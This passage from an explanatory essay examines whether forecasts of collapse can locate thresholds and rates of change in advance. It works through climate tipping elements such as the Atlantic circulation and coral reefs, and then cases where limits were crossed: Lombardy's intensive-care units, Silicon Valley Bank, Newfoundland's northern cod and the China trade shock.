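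*Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity in Adaptation* applied this version of the model to the laying dates of wild birds. According to Pagel and his co-authors, it implies that great tits could withstand warming of nearly 0.5°C a year with their plasticity, but only 0.028°C a year without it, compared with current global warming of about 0.02°C a year. They doubt the higher figure, partly because nobody knows whether plasticity keeps working in conditions that a species has never met. The theory gives a good reason to expect a limit to how fast a species can adapt, but estimates of that limit differ by a factor of eighteen for one of the best-studied wild birds in the world.

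### Peat that heats itself

The compost bomb is a model of peat soil that Catherine Luke and Peter Cox published in 2011. Microbes that rot peat give off heat, and warmer soil makes them rot it faster, which produces more heat. Plants add a fixed amount of dead matter to the soil each year.

If the air warms and then stays at its new temperature, the soil eventually reaches a new balance. The microbes break down peat faster at first, but the store of peat shrinks until they break down only as much each year as the plants add. They then give off the same heat as before the warming. If heat escapes easily enough, the soil can reach this balance at any air temperature, so this model has no level threshold either.

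The soil overheats if the store cannot shrink in time. If each extra degree makes the microbes work 10% faster, the store has to lose about 9% of its carbon per degree to keep the heat they produce steady. When the air warms quickly, the microbes speed up while the store is still nearly full, so they produce more heat than the soil can shed. The soil's temperature shoots up, and a large part of the carbon escapes into the air. The soil cools once the peat has burned down, but the lost carbon does not return.

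Large compost heaps heat up and sometimes catch fire, and some Arctic peat fires smoulder through the winter. Wieczorek and his co-authors say these "zombie wildfires" might accompany a sudden release of carbon from peat. But nobody has observed a whole peatland run away because the air warmed too fast. The critical rate in the model depends on how well the soil holds heat, but it is several degrees a century, faster than the present global average warming of about 2°C a century. So far the compost bomb shows that such a failure is possible in principle.

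### Carbon and mass extinctions

In *Thresholds of Catastrophe in the Earth System* (2017), the geophysicist Daniel Rothman looked for a critical rate in the geological record. He estimated the size and speed of 31 disturbances in the carbon cycle over the past 542 million years, each marked by a shift in the mix of carbon isotopes in rocks. Most of the great mass extinctions coincided with disturbances beyond a certain rate, while most of the milder events stayed below it.

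Rothman argued that the rate matters only for events that last longer than the ocean takes to recover its chemical balance, on the order of ten thousand years. In a shorter event, the ocean has no time to remove the extra carbon, so the total matters instead. He put the critical total for today's ocean at about 310 billion tonnes of carbon and expected people to have added roughly that much by 2100.

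His warning about this century is therefore about the amount of carbon. Two centuries are as short as one on the ocean's timescale, so spreading the same carbon over twice as long would hardly help.

The isotope shifts and the extinctions are data, but the amounts of carbon and the durations are estimates, and it is hard to tell from very old rocks whether a change took a thousand years or fifty thousand. There have been only five great mass extinctions, so chance may explain part of the pattern. The volcanic eruptions behind some of them also did other kinds of damage. The figure for today assumes that a release over a century or two works like those that lasted thousands of years. In 2019 Rothman published a model of the ocean in which a strong enough push sets off a large disturbance that later dies away, which gives his threshold a possible mechanism but doesn't confirm it.

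### What has to catch up, and how fast it can go

People who make a threshold-by-rate argument should be able to name the process that has to catch up and explain why it has a top speed. For the licensing office, the process is clerks handling applications, at most 100 a week. For the great tits, it is evolution, which is limited by how fast the survivors can breed. Toffler never named such a process for the human "biosystem".

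It also helps to imagine the same change spread over a much longer time. If it would do just as much harm, the objection is to the change itself or its total amount, not its speed. If it would do much less harm, something must be catching up in the extra time, and the person making the argument should be able to say what it is.

Whether speed itself can cause the failure determines how much slowing down helps. Suppose that in the simple model with *m* = 1, *L* has to rise by 30 in total. At a speed of 1.1, the system fails by time 9. At 0.9, the whole rise takes 33 units of time instead of 27 and does no harm. Now suppose instead that the system fails when *L* reaches 10, at any speed. It then fails at time 9.1 at a speed of 1.1 and at time 11.1 at a speed of 0.9, so the same slowdown only delays the failure by two units of time.

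Even with a rate threshold, slowing a long-lasting change prevents failure only if the new speed is below the critical rate. In the same model, cutting the speed from 3 to 2 only delays the crossing of the brink from time 0.9 to time 1.6.

A pause can also help if it lasts long enough. When the optimum stops moving, the population in the worked example closes 2.5% of the remaining gap each generation, so it needs about 27 generations to halve the gap. A pause of two or three generations would close very little of it. Anyone who proposes to slow or pause a change, including the development of AI, needs to estimate how quickly whatever has to absorb the change can catch up. They usually have to make that estimate before anyone knows where the threshold is.

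## Ask whether the threshold exists and can be located in advance

People who forecast collapse usually make three claims: that a threshold exists, that it lies at a particular level or speed, and that the change will reach it by a particular date. Each claim needs its own evidence. A walker in fog who hears the sea far below can be sure there is a cliff ahead without knowing whether it is ten metres or a kilometre away. To predict when she will reach it, she needs to know both the distance and how fast she will walk.

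Climate scientists have worked on all three claims for decades. They use the term "tipping element" for a part of the climate system, roughly the size of a subcontinent or larger, in which change starts to reinforce itself once it passes a threshold.

### How the Atlantic circulation could fail

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty surface water north, where it cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and flows back south at depth. The circulation could shut itself down in four steps.

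1. Rain, rivers and melting ice add fresh water to the North Atlantic.
2. Fresher water is less dense, so less of it sinks and the flow weakens.
3. A weaker flow brings less salt north.
4. The north becomes fresher still, which weakens the flow again.

In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel put this loop into a model simple enough to solve by hand. The temperature difference between north and south drives the flow, and the shortage of salt in the north opposes it. Let *s* be the share of the temperature effect that the salt shortage cancels, so that the flow is *q* = 1 − *s*. Fresh water raises *s* by *f* per unit of time, and the flow lowers it by *q* × *s* because it brings salt:

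d*s*/d*t* = *f* − (1 − *s*)*s*

The flow is steady when *f* = (1 − *s*)*s*. The right-hand side has a maximum of 0.25, at *s* = ½, so 0.25 is a level threshold above which no steady northward flow exists. Just before the threshold, the flow still has half its original strength. After a collapse, the model settles into a weak reverse flow that persists for any *f* above zero. Cutting the fresh water back to 0.2, well within the range that sustained the northward flow before the collapse, would therefore not restart that flow.

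The model proves only that such a feedback can create a threshold. Much more detailed models also collapse when researchers add enough fresh water, and many scientists link abrupt climate shifts during the last ice age to changes in this circulation. But the real ocean has other feedbacks. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) lists several that could steady the flow. For example, a weaker circulation would slow the melting of Greenland's ice. The paper also describes models in which the water stops sinking in one region and continues in another, so there may be several smaller thresholds instead of one large one.

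### Temperature ranges for five tipping elements

The first major assessment of tipping elements, in 2008, listed nine. In *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) revised the list and gave each element a temperature range. They drew on more than 200 papers, according to Earth Commission's *Risk of passing multiple climate tipping points escalates above 1.5°C global warming* (2022). Five of their estimates follow, with warming measured from pre-industrial times.

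| Tipping element | Central estimate | Range | Time for the change to play out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3.0°C | 10,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 1.0–3.0°C | 2,000 years |
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C | 1.0–2.0°C | 10 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C | 2.0–6.0°C | 100 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0°C | 1.4–8.0°C | 50 years |

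The ranges are judgements that combine models, observations and evidence from past climates. They are wide, and for the Atlantic circulation the top is almost six times the bottom. Warming is now about 1.4°C, which is already within the ranges for both ice sheets and for coral reefs, and at the lower edge of the range for the Atlantic circulation.

As the last column shows, a tipping date can be ambiguous. Greenland could pass its threshold this decade and still have most of its ice in a thousand years, so its tipping date could mean when the loss becomes self-sustaining or when the ice is gone.

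### Whether coral reefs have passed theirs

Reef-building corals feed on sugars from algae that live inside them. In unusually hot water they expel the algae and turn white, and they starve if the heat lasts. The Global Tipping Points report of October 2025 named warm-water reefs as the first tipping element to reach its threshold. McField and colleagues' central estimate of that threshold is 1.2°C of warming, and they point out that 2024 was hotter than the top of their range, 1.5°C. According to the Guardian's *Planet's 1st Climate Tipping Point Reached, report says*, a bleaching event that began in January 2023 has exposed more than 80% of the world's reefs to extreme heat.

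Recovery times also support the claim. In 2018 the reef scientist Terry Hughes and colleagues found that severe bleaching hit a typical reef once every 25 to 30 years in the early 1980s, but about once every six years by 2016. Even fast-growing corals need ten years or more to grow back, so damage is building up faster than reefs can repair it.

However, the estimate of the threshold has changed. In 2022 the central estimate was 1.5°C, and the range went up to 2.0°C. Long-run warming has not reached that central estimate, and one hot year doesn't change the long-run average. Peter Mumby, a reef scientist at the University of Queensland, accepts that reefs are declining but points to signs that corals can adapt, and thinks some reefs could survive 2°C.

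A global threshold for reefs is also an odd idea, because the world has thousands of separate reefs. Suppose 100 reefs each collapse at a different temperature, spread evenly from 1.0 to 2.0°C. Then 40 have collapsed by 1.4°C and 50 by 1.5°C, so the number of surviving reefs declines in a straight line even though each reef has a sharp threshold.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025) has a title that overstates the evidence. The report says reefs could still survive at a "meaningful scale" if warming returned to 1.2°C as fast as possible. There is strong evidence that reefs are in severe decline and that further warming will make it worse, but much less evidence for a single worldwide threshold at 1.2°C.

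### Slowing recovery as a warning

Nobody can find the Atlantic's threshold by trial and error, so researchers look for signs that a system is approaching one. The best-known sign is slower recovery from small disturbances. In Stommel's model, a small disturbance fades at a rate of √(1 − 4*f*), which falls to zero at the threshold.

Slow recovery shows up in ordinary data. Weather keeps disturbing the flow, and if each disturbance takes longer to fade, the effects add up. The flow then strays further from its average, which raises its variance, and each reading is more like the one before, which raises its autocorrelation.

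| Fresh water *f* | Flow | Recovery rate | Variance, compared with the start | Autocorrelation after one unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.55 |
| 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | no finite value | 1 |

At *f* = 0.24, the system is 96% of the way to the threshold, but the flow has lost only 40% of its strength. The variance has grown fivefold by then, so it is a much clearer warning sign.

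The method has worked in a real ecosystem. Michael Pace and colleagues reported in 2017 that they had slowly fertilised a lake in Michigan while watching these indicators. When the indicators crossed limits chosen beforehand, they stopped fertilising it, and the growing bloom of algae faded. A second lake, which they went on fertilising, developed a large bloom. They could measure a lake many times while it changed, but the ocean would have to be monitored for far longer. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reports up to 250 years' warning of a collapse in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

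### A date for the Atlantic collapse

Continuous direct measurements of the Atlantic circulation began only in 2004. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* cites an estimate that it takes 29 to 67 years of such data just to detect a decline. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, therefore used a substitute that goes back to 1870: the surface temperature of the ocean south of Greenland, minus twice the average warming of the world's sea surface.

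They found that variance and autocorrelation had risen above their natural range by about 1970. They then assumed that the circulation has the same type of threshold as Stommel's and has been approaching it at a constant speed since 1924. In such a system, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the threshold.

In the last table, the recovery rate falls from 0.6 to 0.4 over twenty years. Its square therefore falls from 0.36 to 0.16, and at that pace it will reach zero in another 16 years. But if someone measures the second rate as 0.5 by mistake, the estimate becomes 45 years.

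The published dates have also moved. The Ditlevsens' preprint gave 2057, with a 95% interval of 2034 to 2128. The published paper gave 2025 to 2095, and headlines such as Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* followed. The corrected version gives 2065, with an interval of 2037 to 2109. A coding error accounted for eight years of the change, according to the note the Ditlevsens published with their revised code.

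Corrections of that size matter much less than the assumptions. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, ran the method on artificial data from a system that has no threshold. It predicted a date every time, because it assumes that a threshold exists. They also found that variance in the temperature record seems to rise over time partly because the measurements got better. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, and the software that fills the gaps smooths the early data. With other temperature records and other indirect measures of the circulation, the predicted dates ran from the 2000s to beyond the year 4700, and in some cases there was no date.

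In *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with the corrected version. The first two rows below are the Ditlevsens' results, and the rest are from Morr and colleagues.

| Version of the calculation | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected paper | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Subtract global warming once instead of twice | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
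| Use a looser assumption about one of the constants | 2122 | 2055–2512 |
| Drop that assumption | not given | 2042–2834, or 2042–5108 with improved code |
| Use a curve that can have a threshold but need not | no collapse | none |

The curve in the last row fits the historical data at least as well as the original. Morr and colleagues used it to generate artificial records of an ocean that never collapses. When applied to those records, the Ditlevsens' method typically predicted a collapse around the middle of this century.

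Like the 5.5-year margin on the population doomsday, the narrow interval leaves out the risk that the model is wrong. The Ditlevsens acknowledged that the uncertainty would be larger if other mechanisms were at work, but wrote that they predicted the collapse "with high confidence".

The criticism applies to the date. Ben-Yami and colleagues report that recovery in the Atlantic records has slowed significantly, even after allowing for errors in the data. When they included the same errors in the estimate of the date, they got a range from 2050 to infinity. Evidence can show that a system has become less stable even when it can't be used to predict when the system will fail.

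### The Atlantic evidence of 2025 and 2026

Later studies have not settled the question. *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) applied machine learning to surface temperature and salinity and again predicted a collapse before mid-century. Its agreement with earlier forecasts is weaker support than it seems, because it also extrapolates a trend in surface data to an assumed threshold.

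A better approach is to look for a warning sign that follows from the physics. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) slowly added fresh water to a detailed ocean model. The simulated Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites show the real current drifting north since 1993. This drift is not the abrupt shift seen in the model, but observers could recognise such a shift if it happened.

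Specialists still disagree about the basic facts of the Atlantic circulation (AMOC), as two paper titles show: *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) and *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026). Both could be right, because the circulation can lose stability faster than strength, but in Stommel's model it would lose some of each.

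Climate models don't settle the question either. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that none of the models behind the latest UN climate assessment showed an abrupt collapse of the Atlantic circulation this century, though the assessment expressed less confidence than earlier ones that no such collapse would occur. Some current models do show a collapse within the next two centuries, according to Lohmann. There is also disagreement about what counts as a collapse. A 2025 paper in *Nature* found that the circulation continued in extreme scenarios, but the climate blog RealClimate (2025) replied that the models behaved as before and that the paper used "no collapse" for what earlier studies had called a collapse.

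### When change is too fast for the warning

Early-warning signals rest on the assumption that conditions change slowly enough for the system to stay close to its resting state, but greenhouse gas levels are changing faster than the deep ocean can adjust. When Lohmann simulated a system whose conditions moved quickly past the threshold, its variance did not rise strongly until long afterward.

Measuring a change in variance also takes time. The Ditlevsens used 50 years of data for each measurement. By their figures, a rise in variance would give a useful warning between about 60 and 20 years before the threshold. The rise is too small to detect earlier than that, and later on a random shock is likely to tip the system before it reaches the threshold. If conditions changed twice as fast, the useful period would shrink from about 40 years to 20, but each measurement would still need a long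 record.

Crossing a rate threshold may produce no useful signal, because the resting state can stay stable throughout. In *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026) simulated systems of this kind and found that variance and autocorrelation rose both in runs that tipped and in runs that didn't. They propose a new indicator that also accounts for how outside conditions are changing. It separated the two groups better, but mostly in simulations where the researchers knew the answer.

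Nathaniel and colleagues also describe ten runs of a NASA climate model under the same moderate emissions scenario. The Atlantic circulation stayed fairly strong in eight runs and became much weaker in two. If identical emissions can lead to either outcome, we could predict only the odds, even with a perfect model. Similarly, *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) compared 50,000 simulated records that ended in collapse with 50,000 that did not. The standard indicators did not differentiate the two groups 200 years ahead.

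So a rising signal is a reason to investigate further, and it carries more weight if a known feedback explains it and several independent records agree. The lack of a signal is weak evidence of safety when the change is fast.

### Ecosystems that respond smoothly

There may also be no threshold. The ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues combined 36 earlier reviews, covering about 4,600 measured effects of pressures such as warming and added nutrients on natural communities, in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (2020). If thresholds were common, communities should change little under weak pressure, and their responses should suddenly become larger and more varied above some level. The researchers rarely found such a jump. In most cases, responses grew as the pressure grew.

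They then tested their method on artificial data with a built-in threshold, and a small amount of natural variation was enough to hide it. Pooling data from different places can also hide thresholds, as with the hundred reefs. Field experiments are usually too short to detect feedbacks that take decades. The study is therefore good evidence against expecting a visible threshold in any given ecosystem, but weak evidence that none exists. The case for thresholds has a weakness too. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) points out that most studies of tipping in ecosystems use models instead of data.

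Hillebrand and colleagues concluded that scientists probably can't measure a "safe operating space", a level of pressure below which nature is safe. Steven Lade and colleagues replied in 2021 that data on how responses grow with pressure can still help set limits. This seems right, since speed limits are useful even though the risk of dying in a car crash rises smoothly with speed.

Harm can also be severe when it rises smoothly, without a threshold. In a 2025 article in *Nature Climate Change*, the climate scientist Robert Kopp and colleagues argued that "tipping point" lumps together very different processes and conveys urgency without helping people decide what to do. They also warned that the term leads people to confuse policy targets with properties of the climate. Governments chose 1.5°C as a goal, and nothing in physics makes 1.4°C safe or 1.6°C hopeless. Someone who believes 1.5°C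 is a physical threshold may relax below it and give up above it, though each further tenth of a degree does harm either way.

Uncertainty about a threshold can also make people less willing to act to avoid it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups play a game in which every member would lose money unless the group paid in enough to avert a disaster. Most groups that knew the required amount paid it, but groups that knew only a wide range for it paid too little.

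### How two uncertainties make a date

Suppose the Amazon's threshold lies where Armstrong McKay and colleagues put it, between 2.0 and 6.0°C of warming, with 3.5°C as the best guess. Warming is 1.4°C in 2026 and rising by about 0.2°C a decade, but that rate could fall to 0.1 or rise to 0.3. The year of crossing is 2026 plus the remaining warming divided by the yearly rate.

| Threshold | 0.1°C a decade | 0.2°C a decade | 0.3°C a decade |
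|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0°C | 2086 | 2056 | 2046 |
| 3.5°C | 2236 | 2131 | 2096 |
| 6.0°C | 2486 | 2256 | 2179 |

The best guesses give 2131. The range is 2096 to 2236 if only the pace is uncertain, 2056 to 2256 if only the threshold is, and 2046 to 2486 if both are. The dates in the corners of the table are less likely than the one in the middle, because both guesses have to be wrong in a particular direction. The table leaves out the possibility that warming stops at 1.9°C, in which case there is no crossing date, and the effect of clearing more of the forest, which would probably lower the threshold. All nine dates also depend on the threshold existing.

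These figures can't support a specific forecast of 2131. They also don't justify concluding that there is plenty of time, because the range begins in 2046. If protecting the forest takes thirty years, people would have to start before anyone could know which date was right.

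## Study the cases where the limit was really crossed

Some changes do happen too fast to absorb. This happened in the hospitals of Lombardy in 2020, at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, in the cod fishery off Newfoundland by 1992, and in American factory towns after 2000. This section includes only cases where the limit was crossed, so it can show how limits fail but not how often warnings of this kind come true.

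### Intensive care in Lombardy

Doctors in Codogno found Lombardy's first known local case of Covid-19 on 20 February 2020, and 36 more cases turned up within a day. *Critical Care Utilization for the COVID-19 Outbreak in Lombardy, Italy* (Grasselli et al., 2020) puts the region's capacity at about 720 intensive-care beds. Ordinary patients fill 85 to 90% of them in winter, leaving 72 to 108 free.

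By 7 March, hospitals had admitted 556 Covid patients to intensive care, and 359 were still there, more than three times as many as the free beds could have held. The hospitals made room by opening 130 Covid beds within two days and cancelling non-urgent operations, and they had 482 beds ready by 7 March.

The doctors then projected total admissions to 20 March. A straight line gave 869 and an exponential curve gave 14,542. The straight line was implausible because it implied 24 new patients a day, when hospitals had averaged 37 a day so far. The exponential curve implied that admissions doubled every 2.8 days, so doubling the number of beds in the region would have delayed the point when they ran out by less than three days. The doctors concluded that extra beds could not be enough and that only stricter containment would prevent a collapse. Guzzetta, Poletti and colleagues (2020), in *Potential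 short-term outcome of an uncontrolled COVID-19 epidemic in Lombardy, Italy*, calculated that an uncontrolled epidemic could leave about 37,000 people needing intensive care within three weeks.

The government quarantined Lombardy on 8 March and all of Italy two days later. A later study by Grasselli's network counted 1,591 intensive-care patients up to 18 March, almost twice the straight-line forecast for 20 March but only about a tenth of the exponential one. The quarantine explains little of the shortfall from the exponential forecast, because most people who were critically ill by then had caught the virus before the quarantine began. Earlier measures, such as closing schools, had probably slowed the spread. Also, once the intensive-care beds were full, admissions no longer measured how many people needed one.

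The quarantine took weeks to relieve the hospitals. The number of Covid patients in Lombardy's intensive care kept rising until 3 April, when Italy's civil protection agency counted 1,381. According to *Impact of the First Phase of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the region had 1,400 intensive-care beds at the April peak, up from 861 before the epidemic (Grasselli's starting figure is lower). Doctors had been sending patients to other regions since 8 March. By mid-July, fewer than 50 Covid patients remained in intensive care.

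The hospitals were clearly overwhelmed because patients arrived so fast. By 22 April they had treated about 4,000 critically ill Covid patients, who typically stayed 12 days. If the same patients had arrived evenly over a year, they would have filled about 130 beds at a time, fewer than the 200 freed by cancelling operations alone.

Most of Italy stayed within its intensive-care capacity. *Use of critical care resources during the first 2 weeks* recounts that on 1 March the government ordered hospitals everywhere to add intensive-care beds, after a model predicted that the country would run out by mid-April. *Forecasting national and regional level intensive care unit bed demand during COVID-19* compares beds with patients on 3 April and finds a shortage only in Lombardy and the province of Trento. Elsewhere, the available beds exceeded demand by an average of 50% in the north, 150% in the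 centre and 200% in the south. Those margins assume that other patients filled only half the beds, which is optimistic for winter. The south also had a much smaller outbreak when the national quarantine began, so few patients came and many of its new beds stood empty.

### Silicon Valley Bank

A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash. If many customers want their money at once, it has to borrow or sell assets, and its capacity to pay them depends on how much it can raise in time.

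Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. Federal insurance covered only about 6% of its deposits, so most customers had reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and queued requests to withdraw another $100 billion the following morning, according to Insurance Journal's *Fed Plans Broad Revamp of Bank Oversight After SVB Failure* (2023). The two sums made up about 85% of all deposits. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

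The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) gives figures for earlier runs. The last column is the total divided by the number of days.

| Bank | Year | Share withdrawn | Duration | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | 1984 | 30% | 10 days | 3% |
| Washington Mutual | 2008 | 10.1% | 16 days | 0.6% |
| Wachovia | 2008 | 4.4% | 19 days | 0.2% |
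| First Republic | 2023 | 57% | 7–14 days | 4–8% |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 2023 | 25% | 1 day | 25% |

Customers withdrew as much from Silicon Valley Bank in one day as they would have in 40 days at Washington Mutual's pace. The St. Louis Fedputs more weight on who the depositors were than on smartphones. Many of the bank's start-up customers shared the same investors, who advised them to leave, and the start-ups talked to one another during the run. Large companies could already move money electronically in 1984, and they have accounted for most of the money withdrawn in big runs ever since.

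Supervisors moved much more slowly. In the *Executive Summary* of its inquiry into the failure, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first but also criticised itself. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. One of its directors told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. Staff spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Rules for larger banks applied only after long transition periods, so supervisors would not have stress-tested the bank until 2024. Scheduled supervision hours had fallen by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing quickly.

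There were warnings from July 2022, when the bank began repeatedly failing its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. Managers arranged some extra funding but also made the tests' assumptions milder. In February 2023, staff briefed the Federal Reserve's board on the danger that rising rates posed to banks and cited this bank as an example.

Speed is less clearly the cause of this failure than it was in Lombardy. Steven Kelly, a researcher at Yale, argued in Fortune (2023) that no liquidity rule could be strict enough to protect a "fundamentally unviable bank" from such a run. The Federal Reserve also thought that better arrangements for emergency borrowing would probably not have saved the bank. If they are right, its losses would have made it fail however fast customers left, and the speed of the run mainly determined how much time there was to arrange a sale or an orderly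 closure. Wachovia was in deep trouble too, but its customers left slowly enough for it to find a buyer.

*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used records of payments between banks to identify 22 runs in March 2023, but only two of the banks failed at the time. The survivors borrowed from the Federal Reserve and the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to other banks, and raised the interest they paid on deposits. First Republic survived March but failed on 1 May. The paper also found that many banks with equally weak finances had no run, so weakness alone doesn't explain which banks did.

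The recovery took a weekend for depositors. Rappler reported that on Sunday 12 March, regulators promised to cover every deposit, insured or not, and the Federal Reserve announced a new emergency lending facility. The bank's parent company filed for bankruptcy five days later.

### Northern cod

Each year a healthy fish stock produces more fish than it needs to replace those that die, and boats can take that surplus indefinitely. If they take more, the rest comes out of the stock, which then produces a smaller surplus the following year. The stock is both the absorber and the buffer, so using up the buffer reduces how much fishing the stock can absorb.

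The northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) puts the peak catch at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. The stock shrank until the late 1970s. Canada then took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast and cut back foreign fishing. The stock recovered through much of the 1980s but collapsed in the early 1990s. The government closed the main fishery in July 1992, which put about 30,000 people out of work. The stock reached its lowest level in 1995.

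Managers in the 1980s sensibly planned to catch about a fifth of the cod each year, but they greatly overestimated how many there were. They relied partly on the catch rates of commercial trawlers, which stayed high because the remaining cod gathered in dense shoals and crews got better at finding them. Inshore fishermen, who waited for the cod to come to them, complained for years that the fish were getting fewer and smaller. In 1989 government scientists sharply lowered their estimates and advised a catch of 125,000 tonnes, but the government allowed 235,000.

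A made-up example shows how quickly such an error can do damage. Suppose managers believe that a stock of 1 million tonnes grows by 20% a year, so they allow a catch of 200,000 tonnes every year, which would keep the stock steady. If the true stock is 500,000 tonnes, it grows by only 100,000 in the first year, and the catch reduces it to 400,000. It is down to 280,000 after the second year and 136,000 after the third, and there aren't enough fish left to fill the quota in the fourth.

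Researchers disagree about how much of the collapse was due to fishing. The biologists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing alone explains it. Government scientists also blame extreme cold and a shortage of food after capelin, the small fish that cod depend on, collapsed in 1991. In their current model, causes other than fishing had killed less than a third of the older cod each year. The death rate from those causes then jumped to a level that would kill about 92% in a year. Some of those deaths could be unrecorded catches, because a model can't easily separate fish that starved from fish that crews threw overboard dead. Whichever explanation is right, the quota left no margin for a few bad years.

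The fishery reopened in 2024, after 32 years. Boats reported landing about 28,000 tonnes in 2025, 3.5% of the 1968 peak. In 2026 the government classed the stock as healthy for the first time since the closure. It also claims that no other cod stock in the world now has a larger mass of spawning fish, according to ECO Magazine's *Northern Cod Enters Healthy Zone for First Time Since 1992 Moratorium*. But the stock's classification improved partly because the benchmark changed. Oceana Canada, a campaign group, objects in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) that a few years ago scientists would have called the same amount of fish critically depleted.

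The objection is fair about the label, and government scientists acknowledge in their assessment that lower benchmarks have made the stock look better than the growth in fish alone would justify. But the campaigners go too far when they deny any meaningful increase in cod, because the estimated spawning stock rose from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026. Those estimates are still uncertain. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) reports that the model had been underestimating the spawning stock, the opposite of the error in the 1980s. A year later the scientists stabilized the model by leaving out the tagging data since 2020, which conflicted with the surveys and catches for reasons they could not explain.

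### American towns and Chinese imports

The United States gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization a year later. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that China's share of the manufactured goods Americans bought rose from 2.0% in 2000 to 7.9% in 2007, then levelled off. Towns that made furniture, textiles or electronics faced most of the competition.

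Economists expected the whole American labour market to absorb the loss of factory jobs. Workers would find jobs in other industries or move to other towns, which would spread the losses thinly. In 1992 the economists Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Katz had estimated that when an American state lost jobs, its unemployment rate returned to normal within about five to seven years, mainly because workers moved away. Few people foresaw that Chinese imports would do more lasting damage, although other research had found that workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs tend to earn less permanently, and that those with less education seldom leave a declining area.

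Autor and colleagues compared local labour markets that were more and less exposed to the imports. Below, "one step" means one standard deviation of exposure. In 2000, 10.6% of working-age adults had manufacturing jobs.

| Effect of one step more exposure, as a share of the working-age population in 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Other jobs | +0.5 points | +3.5 points |

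One step more exposure eventually caused about one in seven manufacturing workers to lose their jobs. For ten years, new jobs elsewhere in the local economy offset only about 60% of the loss. After that, they more than offset it, but they were mostly in health care, education, shops and restaurants, where pay is generally lower.

Young adults and immigrants took most of these jobs, rather than the people who had lost out. Manufacturing workers in exposed areas became less likely to take a job in another area, the reverse of what economists had expected. Because the population also grew, the share of adults with a job was still about one percentage point lower in 2019 than it would have been with one step less exposure.

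Newer evidence shows that the harm to the original workers was lasting but less extreme than an earlier summary suggests. SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, which summarizes a 2021 study by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, states that almost all laid-off workers became long-term unemployed. That study compared places. The 2025 study followed individuals and found that employment among people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 fell by nearly one point per step of exposure by 2010 but had mostly caught up by 2019. Many had moved into lower-paid industries, and on average they did not fully recover their earnings.

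Economists disagree most about the national total. According to SCCEI, Autor, Dorn and Hanson attribute 59.3% of all American manufacturing job losses between 2001 and 2019 to the shock. In 2019, Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro used a model of the whole economy and attributed only about 16% of the decline in manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, or 550,000 jobs, to the shock. Robert Feenstra and co-authors found that growth in American exports had created enough jobs to offset much of the loss. In a published comment, Bertrand (2021) also discussed how much of the national decline the shock explains, but she said this was separate from the finding that some communities suffered lasting damage.

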